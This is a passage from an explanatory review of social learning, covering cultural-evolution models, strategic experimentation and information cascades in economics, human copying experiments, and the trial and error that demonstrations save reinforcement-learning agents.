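Trying a bad option wasted an agent's time but could not injure it, and the risk of death was the same whatever the agent did. The tournament therefore leaves out the danger of trial and error and compares the two kinds of learning only by the time they take and the quality of what they find. Agents also could not improve an option after learning it, as people do with tools.

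### When accurate copying and improvement evolve

When each improvement builds on earlier ones, small copying errors matter much more. Ehn and Laland's *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning* (2012) models solutions with successive levels of refinement. A copier with a 99% chance of learning each level correctly learns all levels of a 50-level solution 61% of the time. At 95% per level, this falls to 8%. The model also reproduces Rogers' result.

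Critical social learning solved the paradox in the simpler setting, but it is not stable here if every level adds the same benefit. Each improvement is then worth as much as the last, so a copied solution is never good enough to stop at. Ehn and Laland instead propose an "individual refiner", which copies first and then always tries to improve the result.

Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, ask when natural selection would favour accurate copying in the first place. In their model, a learner estimates the ideal value of each feature of a behaviour, such as the length of a spear, on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with a guess that is wrong by f, gives this guess as much weight as v trials, and pays c for each real trial. The best number of trials is

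n = √(f·v/c) − v.

An accurate copier gets the same estimate without the trials, so it does better than an individual learner if copying a feature costs less than c·n, the cost of the individual learner's trials for that feature. With f = 0.4, v = 2 and c = 0.05, an individual learner makes two trials, so accurate copying does better if it costs less than 0.1 per feature. If a trial costs 0.2, individuals do not experiment, so there is nothing worth copying.

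Less accurate copiers watch samples of others' behaviour and combine them with their own first guess. With v = 2, a copier that sees four samples moves only two thirds of the way from its guess to the demonstrators' average. Some of the improvement is lost each time the behaviour is copied, so refinements cannot build up. Montrey and Shultz find that this kind of copying evolves when individual learning takes many resources and is infrequent, whereas accurate copying requires individual learning to take few resources and be common. Accurate copying also does best with complex behaviours, partly because the fixed amount of resources used by the necessary brain tissue is then spread over more features. They suggest that these stricter conditions could explain why many animals copy but few, if any, build up technology as humans do.

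The second tournament, which drew 51 entries, added a Refine move that let agents improve an option they already knew. Agents that copied a refined option also got its improvements, so an agent that spent time refining soon shared the benefit with others that had not. Miu and colleagues call this a refinement paradox, because everyone gained from living in a population with a history of refinement, but refining was not generally worthwhile for the individual who did it.

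Refining could be worthwhile if an agent did it selectively, as the four best entries all did. Cownden and Lillicrap won again with a strategy that stopped refining when it estimated that the options in use were already highly refined. Once options were highly refined, agents that copied once and then exploited the same option for life could invade a population of more sophisticated learners, because almost any option they copied was good.

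Refinement also removed the unused knowledge that copying had preserved in the first tournament. Once agents had greatly improved one option, they had little reason to learn others, and in one simulation the population came to know and use only one option.

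## Why do groups of rational learners experiment too little?

The snerdwumps in Rogers' model and the agents in the tournaments followed inherited rules. People can reason about what they see, which should help, but economists have found that a group can learn too little even when every member reasons correctly and acts in their own interest. People may leave burdensome experiments to others. They may also sensibly follow the crowd despite having useful evidence of their own, so nobody else learns what they knew.

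### Leaving the experiments to others

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the two-armed bandit to several players who learn from one another's experiments. Information is then a public good. Everyone benefits from an experiment, but only the player who runs it gives up the safe arm's payoff, so each is tempted to wait for the others. Rogers' model is the evolutionary counterpart, in which copiers are the free riders.

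*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) gives exact stopping points for a simpler version. In one of its examples, a group of oil companies can each divide their effort between an old field and a new site. The old field is the safe option and pays s a year. The new site is either bad for every company and never pays, or good for every company and pays a lump sum at each strike, with strikes coming at random times. At a good site, a company working full time makes an average of λ strikes a year and earns an average of g a year, which is more than s. The first strike proves that the site is good. Until then, every month without a strike lowers p, the companies' estimate of the probability that the site is good.

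A company that cared only about immediate income would leave the new site once p fell below s/g. A lone company that plans ahead continues for longer, because a strike would raise its income for years afterwards. If r is the yearly rate at which it discounts future income and μ = r/λ, it stops at

p(alone) = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs).

If N companies cooperate to maximise their joint income, they all keep working at the new site until

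p(group) = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs).

This is lower because a strike by any one of them informs all N.

Suppose the old field pays 1 million a year. A good new site yields a strike worth 20 million once every ten years on average, or 2 million a year. With a discount rate of 10%, μ is 1. A company interested only in immediate income stops when p falls below 1/2, a lone planner stops at 1/3, and a cooperating group of ten stops at 1/12. The table shows the results if p starts at 1/2.

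| | One company alone | Ten companies, each for itself | Ten companies cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at which work on the new site stops | 33% | 33% | 8% |
| Company-years of work without a strike before stopping | 6.9 | 6.9 | 24.0 |
| Chance of giving up on a good site | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| Value to each company (millions a year) | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.36 |

The middle column describes an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no company can do better by changing only its own plan. Keller and colleagues found only one equilibrium in which all the companies behave alike and respond only to the current belief. In that equilibrium, ten companies do no more experimenting in total than one would do alone, and they do it more slowly. When p is 40%, a lone company would still put all its effort into the new site. In the group of ten, each company puts in 1.5% of its effort, which adds up to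 15% of one company's effort. As p approaches 33%, their effort falls to zero.

Near the point where it would be best for the group to stop, the total benefit of another experiment to the ten companies just covers its cost. Each company gets only a tenth of that benefit but would pay the whole cost of running the experiment itself, so it stops much earlier.

Bolton and Harris also identified an "encouragement effect" that works against free-riding. A player may experiment more now because good news would prompt others to experiment, and the player could learn from their results. The effect is absent from the oil example because the first strike settles the question, so the company that makes it has nothing more to learn from the others. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, changed the model so that bad options sometimes yield rewards too, and the effect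 returned in every equilibrium of the kind they studied.

Free-riding also depends on how players respond to one another. Keller and colleagues found that companies can get close to the efficient amount of experimentation, though not the efficient speed, by taking turns at smaller and smaller steps. Hörner, Klein and Rady show in *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games* that fully efficient equilibria exist in a broad class of these games if payoffs fluctuate continuously and players can base their choices on more than the current belief. Morishita and Suzuki describe the laboratory evidence on whether people free-ride in this way as mixed.

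### When choices stop revealing what people know

In the oil example, everyone sees every result, but people often see only what others chose. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a long line of rational people can then settle on the wrong choice. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

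Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to adopt a new crop, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private hint, such as the look of a test plot, that is right two times in three. Each also sees every earlier farmer's decision, but not their hints or harvests. A farmer who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first farmer follows the hint. If the second farmer's hint matches the first farmer's decision, the second makes the same decision. If it doesn't, the two hints cancel out and the second farmer tosses a coin. Both farmers are right with probability 5/9, both are wrong with probability 2/9, and they choose differently with probability 2/9.

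If the first two farmers both adopted, the odds that the crop is good are 5 to 2. A negative hint halves these odds to 5 to 4, which still favours adopting, so the third farmer adopts whatever their own hint was. This is an information cascade, in which people make the same choice regardless of their private evidence. If the first two split, their hints cancel out and the third farmer is in the same position as the first. Each pair is 2.5 times as likely to start a correct cascade as a wrong one, so the cascade that eventually forms is wrong with probability 2/7, or about 29%, compared with 33% for a farmer who ignores everyone else.

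Later decisions add no information. The fourth farmer knows that the third would have adopted with either hint, so the third decision reveals nothing about that farmer's hint. The fourth farmer, and every farmer after that, therefore faces the same odds of 5 to 2. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten farmers is about 1 in 1,800. If 21 farmers had pooled their hints and followed the majority, they would have been wrong 5.6% of the time.

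A cascade breaks easily because it rests on so little evidence. Suppose someone publishes a negative test result that is no more reliable than one farmer's hint. However many farmers have already adopted the crop, the odds fall to 5 to 4, and the next farmer with a negative hint rejects it. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why fashions that look firmly established can suddenly collapse.

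### Finer choices and visible results

The farmers learn so little from one another partly because each can only plant the crop or not. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the research since 1992, that people can keep learning when choices vary with every small change in belief. If farmers could plant any share of their land, and did best by matching that share to the probability that the crop was good, the first would plant two thirds or one third. The second would plant four fifths, half or one fifth. Anyone watching could work out every farmer's hint, and later farmers would become almost certain of the truth.

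A limit on the range of choices can bring cascades back. If nobody may plant more than three quarters of their land, three positive hints in a row are enough to start one, because the fourth farmer then plants the maximum even after a negative hint. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any point on a line, but only the exact right point earns a reward. They therefore have no reason to shift their choices slightly to reflect their own evidence, and herds still form around wrong choices.

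Seeing results helps in a different way. Suppose everyone learns whether the crop is good as soon as one farmer has grown it. A bad crop never spreads beyond its first grower. A good crop fails only if the first two farmers both reject it, which happens with probability 2/9. Since half of all crops are good, the chance of a wrong herd falls from 2/7 to 1/9. The remaining errors are all good crops that nobody tried. The survey describes a similar problem with two uncertain options. If people find that the first yields 1, they may stay with it and never discover that the other yields 2.

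### Why sharing results can backfire

Publishing results makes cascades less harmful but can make free-riding worse. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies two players who take turns choosing between a safe and a risky option and see each other's choices but not the payoffs. Any success proves that the risky option is good, so a player who has had one sticks with it. When one player keeps choosing the risky option, the other suspects a success and becomes more willing to experiment. Even a player who has had no success therefore has a reason to continue, because one more experiment may lead the other player to run another.

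If the option is bad, players with private payoffs run at least as many experiments before giving up as they would if payoffs were public. In equilibria where players don't randomise, they run at least the socially optimal number and at most twice that. Private payoffs can therefore lead to too much experimentation instead of too little. In an earlier paper with the same title, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015) found that private payoffs can support the social optimum exactly if success is not too likely in any one trial and players start out optimistic enough.

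The two problems call for different treatment. The farmers get their hints without having to experiment and each acts only once, so they have no experiments to leave to others, and publishing harvests doesn't harm the group. But oil companies that can see one another's drilling results have a reason to wait for others to drill first.

Seeing others' choices can help people even when they already see all the evidence behind those choices. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 606 participants. Over 20 rounds, groups of eight guessed whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls, and after each guess every member saw a ball drawn from it. Each ball had a 60% chance of being the majority colour. Some groups saw all their members' draws, while others saw all the draws and all the guesses. The guesses contained no information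 beyond the draws, but participants who saw them were right more often. They relied on others' guesses almost only when the draws were close to evenly balanced, which made the majority hard to judge.

Agranov and colleagues also ran groups in which participants saw their own draws and everyone's guesses. These groups did better than participants working alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When participants could also see everyone's draws, the larger groups did better than the smaller ones.

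### Hiding early choices

Cascades start early, so another remedy is to keep the first people from seeing one another's choices. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) gives an example in which everyone normally follows the first person, who is wrong about a third of the time. If the second person can't see the first choice, the third has two independent choices to combine with a private hint, and the chance of a wrong herd falls to about 7/27, or 26%.

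The gain grows with the number of people who decide without seeing what others chose. In the crop example, suppose that the first few farmers decide without seeing each other's decisions and that all later farmers see every earlier decision.

| Farmers who decide without seeing anyone | Chance that the herd ends up wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% |
| 2 | 23.8% |
| 10 | 11.6% |
| 20 | 5.3% |

The survey calls these early farmers "sacrificial lambs", but their sacrifice is small. Ten farmers who decide alone make an average of 3.3 mistakes in total, compared with 3.0 if each can see the farmers before them. The next three farmers' better decisions make up for the difference.

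For the group to keep learning, some people have to see nobody else's choice. Restricting everyone's view a little is not enough. If each person sees the choice of one randomly chosen predecessor, that choice eventually becomes more informative than a private hint, so everyone copies and learning stops. A related precaution is for the best-informed people to speak last, since others tend to defer to them. According to the survey, judges in the ancient Sanhedrin voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts still do, including those of the US Navy.

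Letting people choose when to act can make the problem worse. In one model in the survey, some people have better evidence than others, and everyone else waits for the best-informed person to act. They then copy that person immediately, so the whole group's choice depends on one person's evidence.

### Paying for experiments and dissent

In theory, sharing the cost of experiments would remedy free-riding. Keller and colleagues' equations imply that if the ten oil companies split the income lost on every experiment equally, each would keep experimenting until p reached 1/12. In practice, they would need a way to check who was really experimenting.

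Groups could also reward people who publish what they find. Mesoudi, Jiménez and colleagues model this in *From information free-riding to information sharing*. In their model, innovators who share their discoveries can spread among people who only copy if the reward for sharing exceeds the payoff they lose by innovating. The value of the innovation doesn't affect this condition, because copiers get it too. But when innovators can keep discoveries secret, more valuable discoveries are more worth hiding, so the reward needed to keep people sharing rises as knowledge accumulates and innovations become more valuable.

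Spending a whole budget on better private evidence can leave a group worse off than spending part of it. In *Observational Learning with a Budget*, Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025) consider buyers whose private hints are right 70% of the time, whether the product is good or bad. If buyers follow their own hint when the evidence is tied, the herd is right 84% of the time. If the hints become slightly more accurate for bad products only, this falls to about 75%. A purchase is then slightly stronger evidence than a negative hint, so if the first person buys, everyone follows.

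Brandl and colleagues asked whether a planner who controls what people see, and can also pay them, could keep the expected total number of mistakes finite. In their model, a few people have extremely strong private evidence, so every wrong herd eventually ends. But if such evidence is rare enough, the expected number of mistakes is infinite under any rule for what to reveal. When people receive more accurate information about others' choices, they use their own evidence less, so their choices reveal less of it.

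A planner can solve the problem by subsidizing people who go against the herd, which makes those with strong contrary evidence more willing to act on it. The planner has to keep offering subsidies close to the full value of being right, and the total offered is infinite. But few people accept them, and the planner can keep the expected payout as small as it likes.

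## Do people copy when it pays?

The best strategies in the computer tournament learned almost entirely by copying. People in experiments copy much less, and usually less than would earn them the most. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* (Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues, 2015) lists studies from Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden that found this result using several different tasks.

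### How much people copy

In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) ran an online quiz that 225 people completed in groups of up to ten. Each of the 100 questions had two possible answers. Players could answer directly or press "Ask Someone Else" and take another group member's answer. Sixty-eight players never copied, another 87 copied on fewer than ten questions, and only 19 copied on more than half.

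Copying seems to have been worthwhile, since players who copied more often had higher scores in the groups that had information about who was doing well. But most players had little financial reason to copy. Everyone received $10, and only a score above 85% earned a further $20, so someone heading for 65% would earn no extra money for a few more right answers. Some may also have felt that copying was dishonest. In a pilot version that used the word "copy", players' comments suggested that the word reminded them of cheating on a test.

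Mesoudi and colleagues paid participants for every improvement, in a task that is harder to solve alone. Participants designed a virtual arrowhead by setting its height, width, thickness, shape and colour, and earned more "calories" on each hunt the closer the design came to hidden best values. Eight designs each scored higher than any similar design, so a person who improved an arrowhead step by step could get stuck on one that was good but not the best. Before almost every hunt, participants could either adjust their own design or copy that of one of five earlier players, whose scores they could see. Those players had learned entirely alone, so there was always fresh information to copy.

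The 292 participants were British students, students in the mainland Chinese city of Chao Zhou, students in Hong Kong, and Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain. In the first season of 30 hunts, British men copied on about 14% of hunts and British women on about 19%, according to the fitted statistical model. Mainland Chinese men copied on about 26% and mainland Chinese women on about 33%. The Hong Kong and immigrant students copied about as much as the British. In the second season, people who copied more scored higher in all four groups.

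These differences make it unlikely that a low rate of copying is a fixed human trait. Mesoudi and colleagues suggest that Western influence has made the Hong Kong and immigrant students rely more on their own trials. The evidence for this is thin, because the samples were small groups of students and their answers to a questionnaire about individualism did not predict how much they copied. An earlier study in Bolivia also found too little copying, so the divide is not simply between the West and everywhere else.

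In the third season, the best design changed three times without warning. Theory predicts less copying when knowledge goes out of date, but the British, Hong Kong and immigrant students copied more than before. They may have copied because they were uncertain. Copying was also reasonable in this game, because the earlier players had faced the same changes on the same hunts, so their designs were no more outdated than the participants' own.

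People make especially poor use of other people's failures. In the arrowhead experiment in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* (2022), participants who could learn from others' successes did much better than those who worked alone. Participants who could learn only from others' failures did no better than those who worked alone, although they consulted the information just as often. Fairly simple computer programs could use the same failures to improve their scores.

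### Whom people copy

When people do copy, they are good at picking someone successful. Brand's players chose the highest scorer available 94% of the time when they could see scores. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (2020), participants saw a demonstrator's choices but not the results. Some demonstrators made the best choice 80% of the time and others only 20%, and participants imitated the skilled ones more. But in the immersive foraging game in *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging* (2025), players were somewhat drawn to successful peers even when the game scattered resources at random and a peer's success gave no clue to where more might be.

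Success is often hard to observe, and people may then copy whoever others copy or respect. Psychologists call this prestige bias. Brand and colleagues tested it in the second part of the quiz, where players who asked for help chose what to see about the others. Some chose between a meaningless ID number and how often the group had copied each person in the first part, when scores were visible. They clearly preferred the copying record. Players who chose between the record and the scores themselves preferred the scores. In a third set of groups, the record meant little because nobody had seen any scores in the first part. There was no strong evidence that these players preferred it to the ID numbers.

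The players thus used prestige as a substitute for evidence of success. Prestige can do this only if somebody can recognise success first. The three best players in the experiment, who all scored above 90%, were in the groups that never saw scores, and others copied them only two, three and five times.

Copying the majority is harder to identify, because even a person who copies someone at random will follow a 70% majority 70% of the time. Some theories of culture depend on people following the majority more often than that, because only then would copying make a group more uniform. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, invited zoo visitors to write or draw answers on cards and varied the mix of cards already on display. The visitors followed the majority about as often as random copying would predict, or less often.

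In *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, Morishita, Murawski and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred to watch a partner who explored less. They had expected the opposite, since a learner who wants to free-ride should prefer someone who explores a lot. Participants watched two partners, actually computer programs, choose among three options that paid off 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. They then picked one partner to watch in a new game, where they saw that partner's choices and rewards but not the results of their own choices.

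The two programs learned in the same way but differed in how randomly they chose. Under the formula that controlled them, a steady partner that had learned the true odds would pick the best option 99% of the time, and a noisy partner that had learned them would do so 46% of the time. The main experiment had 55 participants, and the researchers registered the sample size and central test in advance. Most participants preferred the steady partner, and the fitted model implies that a typical participant picked the noisy one a little over a quarter of the time.

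The steady partner also won more, so its steadiness may not have been the main reason participants chose it. In a further analysis, a partner's performance predicted participants' choices more strongly than its predictability did, and the amount of information the partner produced had no reliable effect. A better test would include a partner that explores widely and still does well.

Imitators tended to choose steady partners, and emulators tended to choose noisy ones. Among the 52 people who picked each kind at least once, the same person imitated more when watching a steady partner, so the choice of partner may shape how people learn rather than the other way round. These comparisons need repeating because Morishita and colleagues had not planned them in advance.

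### Does watching others reduce exploration?

If people free-ride, they should explore less when they can learn from others. Witt, Lala and colleagues (2024) found this in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, using a bandit task where group members' payoffs were related but not identical. *Insights about the common generative rule underlying an information foraging task* (2022) compared pairs with people searching alone over 25 trials. Pairs and individuals did not differ reliably in the first eight trials, but after that the pairs tried fewer new options.

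Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Observational Learning of Exploration-Exploitation Strategies in Bandit Tasks*, Danwitz and Von Helversen (2025) had participants choose among nine options, either alone or while watching a fictitious player. According to Morishita and Suzuki, people who watched a highly exploratory player explored more themselves. Danwitz describes the players as equally good, so differences in skill do not explain this.

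Both results could be right. Members of a group that shares its discoveries soon have less left to find out, so they may explore less even if no one is leaving the work to others. Someone who watches a single player and tends to imitate will explore more if that player does.

Following others can also correct an early mistake. If a forager gives up on the far wood after one bad trip but the neighbours still go there, even a mild tendency to follow them may lead the forager to try it again. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias in risky decision making* (2022) reports simulations in which modest conformity improved group decisions by getting individuals to gather more information. Online experiments with people gave consistent results.

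### Learning whom to copy

Researchers have described at least 26 rules for when and whom to copy, and many models treat these rules as fixed. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose instead that people acquire many of them through ordinary reward learning, so that someone who has often done well by following the majority will follow it again.

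In their model, a learner judges an option by its features. For someone deciding whether to hunt rabbit, these might be the rabbit itself and the share of other people hunting rabbit. The estimated value Q of the option is

Q = s(rabbit) × w(rabbit) + s(others) × w(others),

where each s is the strength of a feature and each w is a learned weight. After a reward R, every weight changes by

α × (R − Q) × s,

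where α is the speed of learning.

Suppose that α is 0.2, both weights start at zero, and 80% of others hunt rabbit. The learner hunts rabbit and earns a reward of 1. The weight on the rabbit rises to 0.2 and the weight on others' choices to 0.16. A second success raises them to about 0.33 and 0.27. The learner then faces two unfamiliar options, one chosen by 80% of others and one by 20%. Their estimated values differ by 0.27 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.16. After only two rewards, the learner follows the majority 83% of the time, given the degree of randomness that Schultner and colleagues use in their illustrations.

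Six experiments with 1,941 participants tested the model. In the first, people chose 50 times between two colours, one of which paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, while seeing how many of 100 others had picked each. Some participants saw most of the others pick the better colour, and the rest saw most pick the worse one. Everyone then chose between two equally good new colours. Later experiments repeated the test with four options and with a different task, in which participants estimated how many items were on a screen and could revise the estimate after seeing someone else's.

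| What the researchers measured afterwards | Majority had been a good guide | Majority had been a bad guide |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the majority, two options | 92% | 30% |
| Followed the majority, four options | 73% | 14% |
| Influence of another person's estimate (median) | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The same thing happened when participants saw others' average payoffs instead of their choices. When payoffs and popularity pointed to different options, people followed whichever had predicted reward before.

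If a single process handles social and other information, the two should compete. In the example above, a hunter who could not see others would have given the rabbit a weight of 0.36 after two successes, instead of 0.33. The last experiment showed this kind of competition. Participants learned about one pair of colours on their own and another pair while seeing others' choices. Later they preferred the good colour they had learned about on their own to an equally good one from the other pair. Of the two bad colours, they preferred the one they had learned about while seeing others' choices, as the model predicts, although that evidence was weaker.

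These experiments show that a few minutes of reward can change how people copy, but they don't show that reward created the copying habits people already had. The best-fitting version of the model generally included an initial tendency to rely on social information. The "others" in the experiments were computer programs. Schultner and colleagues say that confirming the theory would take close study of children's everyday experience.

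The theory does explain why people differ so much. Simulated learners in the same environment ended up copying to different degrees because some had better luck with it than others. On average, they learned to copy more when some options were fatal, and less when payoffs changed often or when learners who chose the same option had to share the reward. A similar process might explain the differences between Chinese and British students, though nobody has tested this.

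Natural selection may also favour different rules for copying in different species. In Taylor-Davies's simulations of mushroom foragers, social learning spread most when agents could perceive a moderate number of the features that made a mushroom safe. Agents that perceived very few had little to learn from their equally ignorant neighbours, and agents that perceived nearly all of them could manage alone.

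With low capacity, copying the fittest agent spread further than following the majority, because a few lucky agents knew much more than the rest. With higher capacity, following the majority spread further. If each of 11 agents is independently right 60% of the time, for example, their majority is right 75% of the time. But when most agents are wrong, following the majority is worse than copying one at random. Both rules are harder to use than they appear in the model, where agents could always identify the fittest individual and the majority without effort or error.

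### Copying and then changing

Copying is most useful where trial and error gives little guidance. Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016) used two versions of the arrowhead game in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*. In one, a design close to the best earned nearly as much, so people could improve their designs step by step. In the other, a design close to the best earned little, and its score didn't show which changes would improve it. Copying helped more in the second version, because it could give a player a good design that they were unlikely to reach through small changes. Even so, people copied less than would have benefited them.

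Outside the laboratory, people can copy something and improve it at the same time. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) examined 19 week-long contests run by the software company MathWorks. For most of each contest, every entry's code and score were public, and anyone could reuse the code. Only 3.8% of the 47,967 entries contained at least 50% new code, and half of all entries were nearly identical to the leading entry at the time.

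About 6% of entries took the lead. Among these, small changes to the leading code ("tweaks") outnumbered new approaches ("leaps") by 16 to 1, compared with 2 or 3 to 1 among all entries, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But a successful leap improved the score about 11 times as much on average as a successful tweak, so leaps contributed roughly two fifths of the total improvement. Entries also became more alike during a contest, which can happen because everyone copies the same leader and isn't necessarily a sign of conformity.

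The programmers who most often took the lead mixed copying with innovation. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, found that people rarely overtook the leading entry if they always stayed close to it or never built on it. It is unclear how much the mix itself helped, because leading programmers also submitted about ten times as many entries as the others. More entries give a person more chances both to take the lead and to vary their approach, and the main statistical model did not control for this.

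Unlike in Brand's quiz, prestige mattered in the contests even though scores were public. Contestants borrowed more from people who had led another contest than the scores of those people's code would predict. This might have been sensible if good programmers wrote code that was easier to improve, which the scores didn't measure.

### Children who copy too much

Adults in these experiments mostly copied too little, whereas young children sometimes copy actions that achieve nothing. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees and children*, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed chimpanzees and children how to get a reward from a puzzle box with a stick. Some of the actions were useless, but this was visible only when the box was transparent. Chimpanzees generally left out the useless actions when they could see inside. Children aged three and four tended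 to copy them whether or not they could see inside, a habit psychologists call over-imitation.

Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to stop children from copying unnecessary actions. They first trained the children to point out such actions and later told them to do only what was needed, but many still copied the useless steps on a new box. The researchers concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as part of how an object works.

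In *When the Transmission of Culture Is Child's Play* (2012), children who had watched an adult open boxes with extra actions reproduced those actions at high rates. Seven of eight children who saw no demonstration also opened the boxes, and none of them performed the extra actions. The copying therefore cannot be explained just by children not knowing how to open the boxes.

Children may instead copy for social reasons. They may want to please the adult or be like other people, or they may think the extra steps are the proper way to do the task. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) tested copying where people had little reason to please anyone. Two experimenters posed as zoo visitors, and one opened a puzzle box in view of a real visitor. Both children and adults copied useless actions, although they did not know they were in an experiment and had not interacted with the demonstrator.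 This counts against a wish to please as the whole explanation, but people could still have believed that the extra steps were the proper method.

Over-imitation can also be sensible for a learner who cannot tell which steps matter. A child who copies everything, like the archer who copied every feature of an uncle's bow, gets the useful parts too, and the useless steps on a puzzle box take only a few seconds.

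Teaching can do more harm if it discourages children from looking further. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, gave preschool children a toy with several hidden functions. When an adult deliberately taught one function, children explored less and found fewer of the others than children who saw the adult discover it by accident or who saw no demonstration. The children may have reasoned that a knowledgeable teacher would have shown them anything else worth finding. In support of this, children explored more when the teacher was interrupted right after the demonstration and so might have had more to show them.

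What a teacher passes on may affect how much a learner explores. In *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2026), some participants received a finished solution from an earlier participant and others received a rule of thumb. Over the whole task, those given a solution scored 18% more than people working without help, and those given a rule of thumb scored 16% more. The finished solution led to a slightly higher total because people spent more of their trials using it, but by the last trial the two groups did not reliably differ.

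## How much trial and error do demonstrations save a machine?

A machine that learns alone may never succeed even once, and so may have nothing to learn from. It can therefore lose far more than people in experiments, who often lose a few points because they copy too little. How much trial and error a demonstration saves depends on how the machine would have explored without it.

### Opening a lock by trial and error

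The combination lock that Foster and Rakhlin describe, which rewards only a complete sequence of right actions, is an extreme case. With two actions at each of 20 steps, a program that acts at random needs about a million attempts on average. A program that copies a single demonstration of the whole sequence opens the lock on its first attempt.

But few sensible learners would act at random. A program that can detect how far each attempt got can repeat the actions already found to be right, then guess at the first unsolved step. If the guess is wrong, the attempt ends, but the other action must be right, so each step causes at most one failed attempt.

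| What the program has to go on | Attempts needed to open a 20-step lock |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | About 1,049,000 on average |
| Memory of which whole sequences failed | About 524,000 on average |
| Memory of what happened at each step | 11 on average, 21 at most |
| One demonstration | 1 |

Memory alone halves the number of attempts a program needs, but seeing which step went wrong saves far more. If a program can already see that, a demonstration saves it about ten attempts instead of a million.

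Foster and Rakhlin analyse a general method of this kind, called UCB-VI. The program counts how often it has taken each action in each situation and adds a bonus to the action's estimated value. The bonus is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the count, so after 100 trials it is a tenth of what it was after one. The larger bonus for rarely taken actions leads the program to try them. The method's regret grows only polynomially with the number of situations, actions and steps.

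Agents built on language models don't always explore this systematically. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) gave such agents eight attempts at a lock with three different digits, which has 720 possible codes. One method, ICPI, never earned a reward and ended up acting at random. Agents using another method, Reflexion, wrote comments on their failures, which early in learning generally encouraged them to test new digits.

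### When there is too much to remember

Counting visits works only if the program returns to the same situation and recognises it. A robot's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so nearly every situation looks new.

A machine may see many different images that come from only a few situations. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a "diabolical" lock with 100 steps and ten possible actions at each. Random actions earn the best reward with probability 10^−100. A program that remembered each step would need at most 901 attempts to open an ordinary lock of this size, but the diabolical version hides the steps behind complicated observations and adds misleading rewards. The paper's algorithm, HOMER, learns which observations are interchangeable and then explores the much smaller set of underlying situations.

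A simpler remedy, which does not require a count, is a bonus for unfamiliar observations. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested this on locks where actions had the opposite effect 10% of the time. On longer locks, a standard reinforcement-learning method found the reward only with the bonus, and only after many attempts.

In other tasks there really are too many situations. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) considers a branching path on which the learner goes left or right at every fork and never returns to an earlier fork in the same attempt. With 20 levels, the path has about a million situations and 524,288 endpoints. The penalty at each endpoint varies randomly from one visit to the next. No dead ends rule out half of the options early, and each attempt gives information about only one endpoint, so remembering earlier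 attempts helps much less than it does with the lock.

Sun and Venkatraman's team proved that any reinforcement-learning algorithm on this problem has regret of at least the order of √(S × N) over N attempts, where S is the number of situations. A learner with an expert adviser can keep its regret to the order of ln S, however many attempts it makes. For the 20-level path, √S is about 1,000 and ln S is about 14. The adviser helps so much because each answer, starting at the first fork, eliminates half of the remaining endpoints.

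This adviser provides much more than a demonstration. In every situation the learner reaches, the adviser states the expected future loss from each action, including actions an expert would never take. A forager would be doing the same by walking beside the newcomer and explaining how bad each mushroom would be. If the adviser's estimates are noisy, regret again grows with √N, but it still depends only on the logarithm of S.

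The gap is also smaller on ordinary problems. Sun and Venkatraman's team compared their method's guaranteed regret on such problems with that of a leading reinforcement-learning algorithm. The ratio was about √(H × A × S), where H is the number of steps, A the number of actions and S the number of situations. With 20 steps, two actions and 100 situations, the ratio is about 63. Part of that gap came from the algorithms available at the time. The best rate that Foster and Rakhlin give for reinforcement learning grows with √S, as the guarantee for imitation does, so the number of situations no longer widens the gap.

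Demonstrations can save a learner exponentially many attempts even when they don't show the expert's actions. In *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) studied learners that see only which situations an expert passes through. On a branching path with H levels, learning from reward alone takes on the order of 2^H attempts. A learner that has watched the expert once needs only about H, because it can use a form of emulation, trying an action at each fork and checking whether it has reached the same place as the expert.

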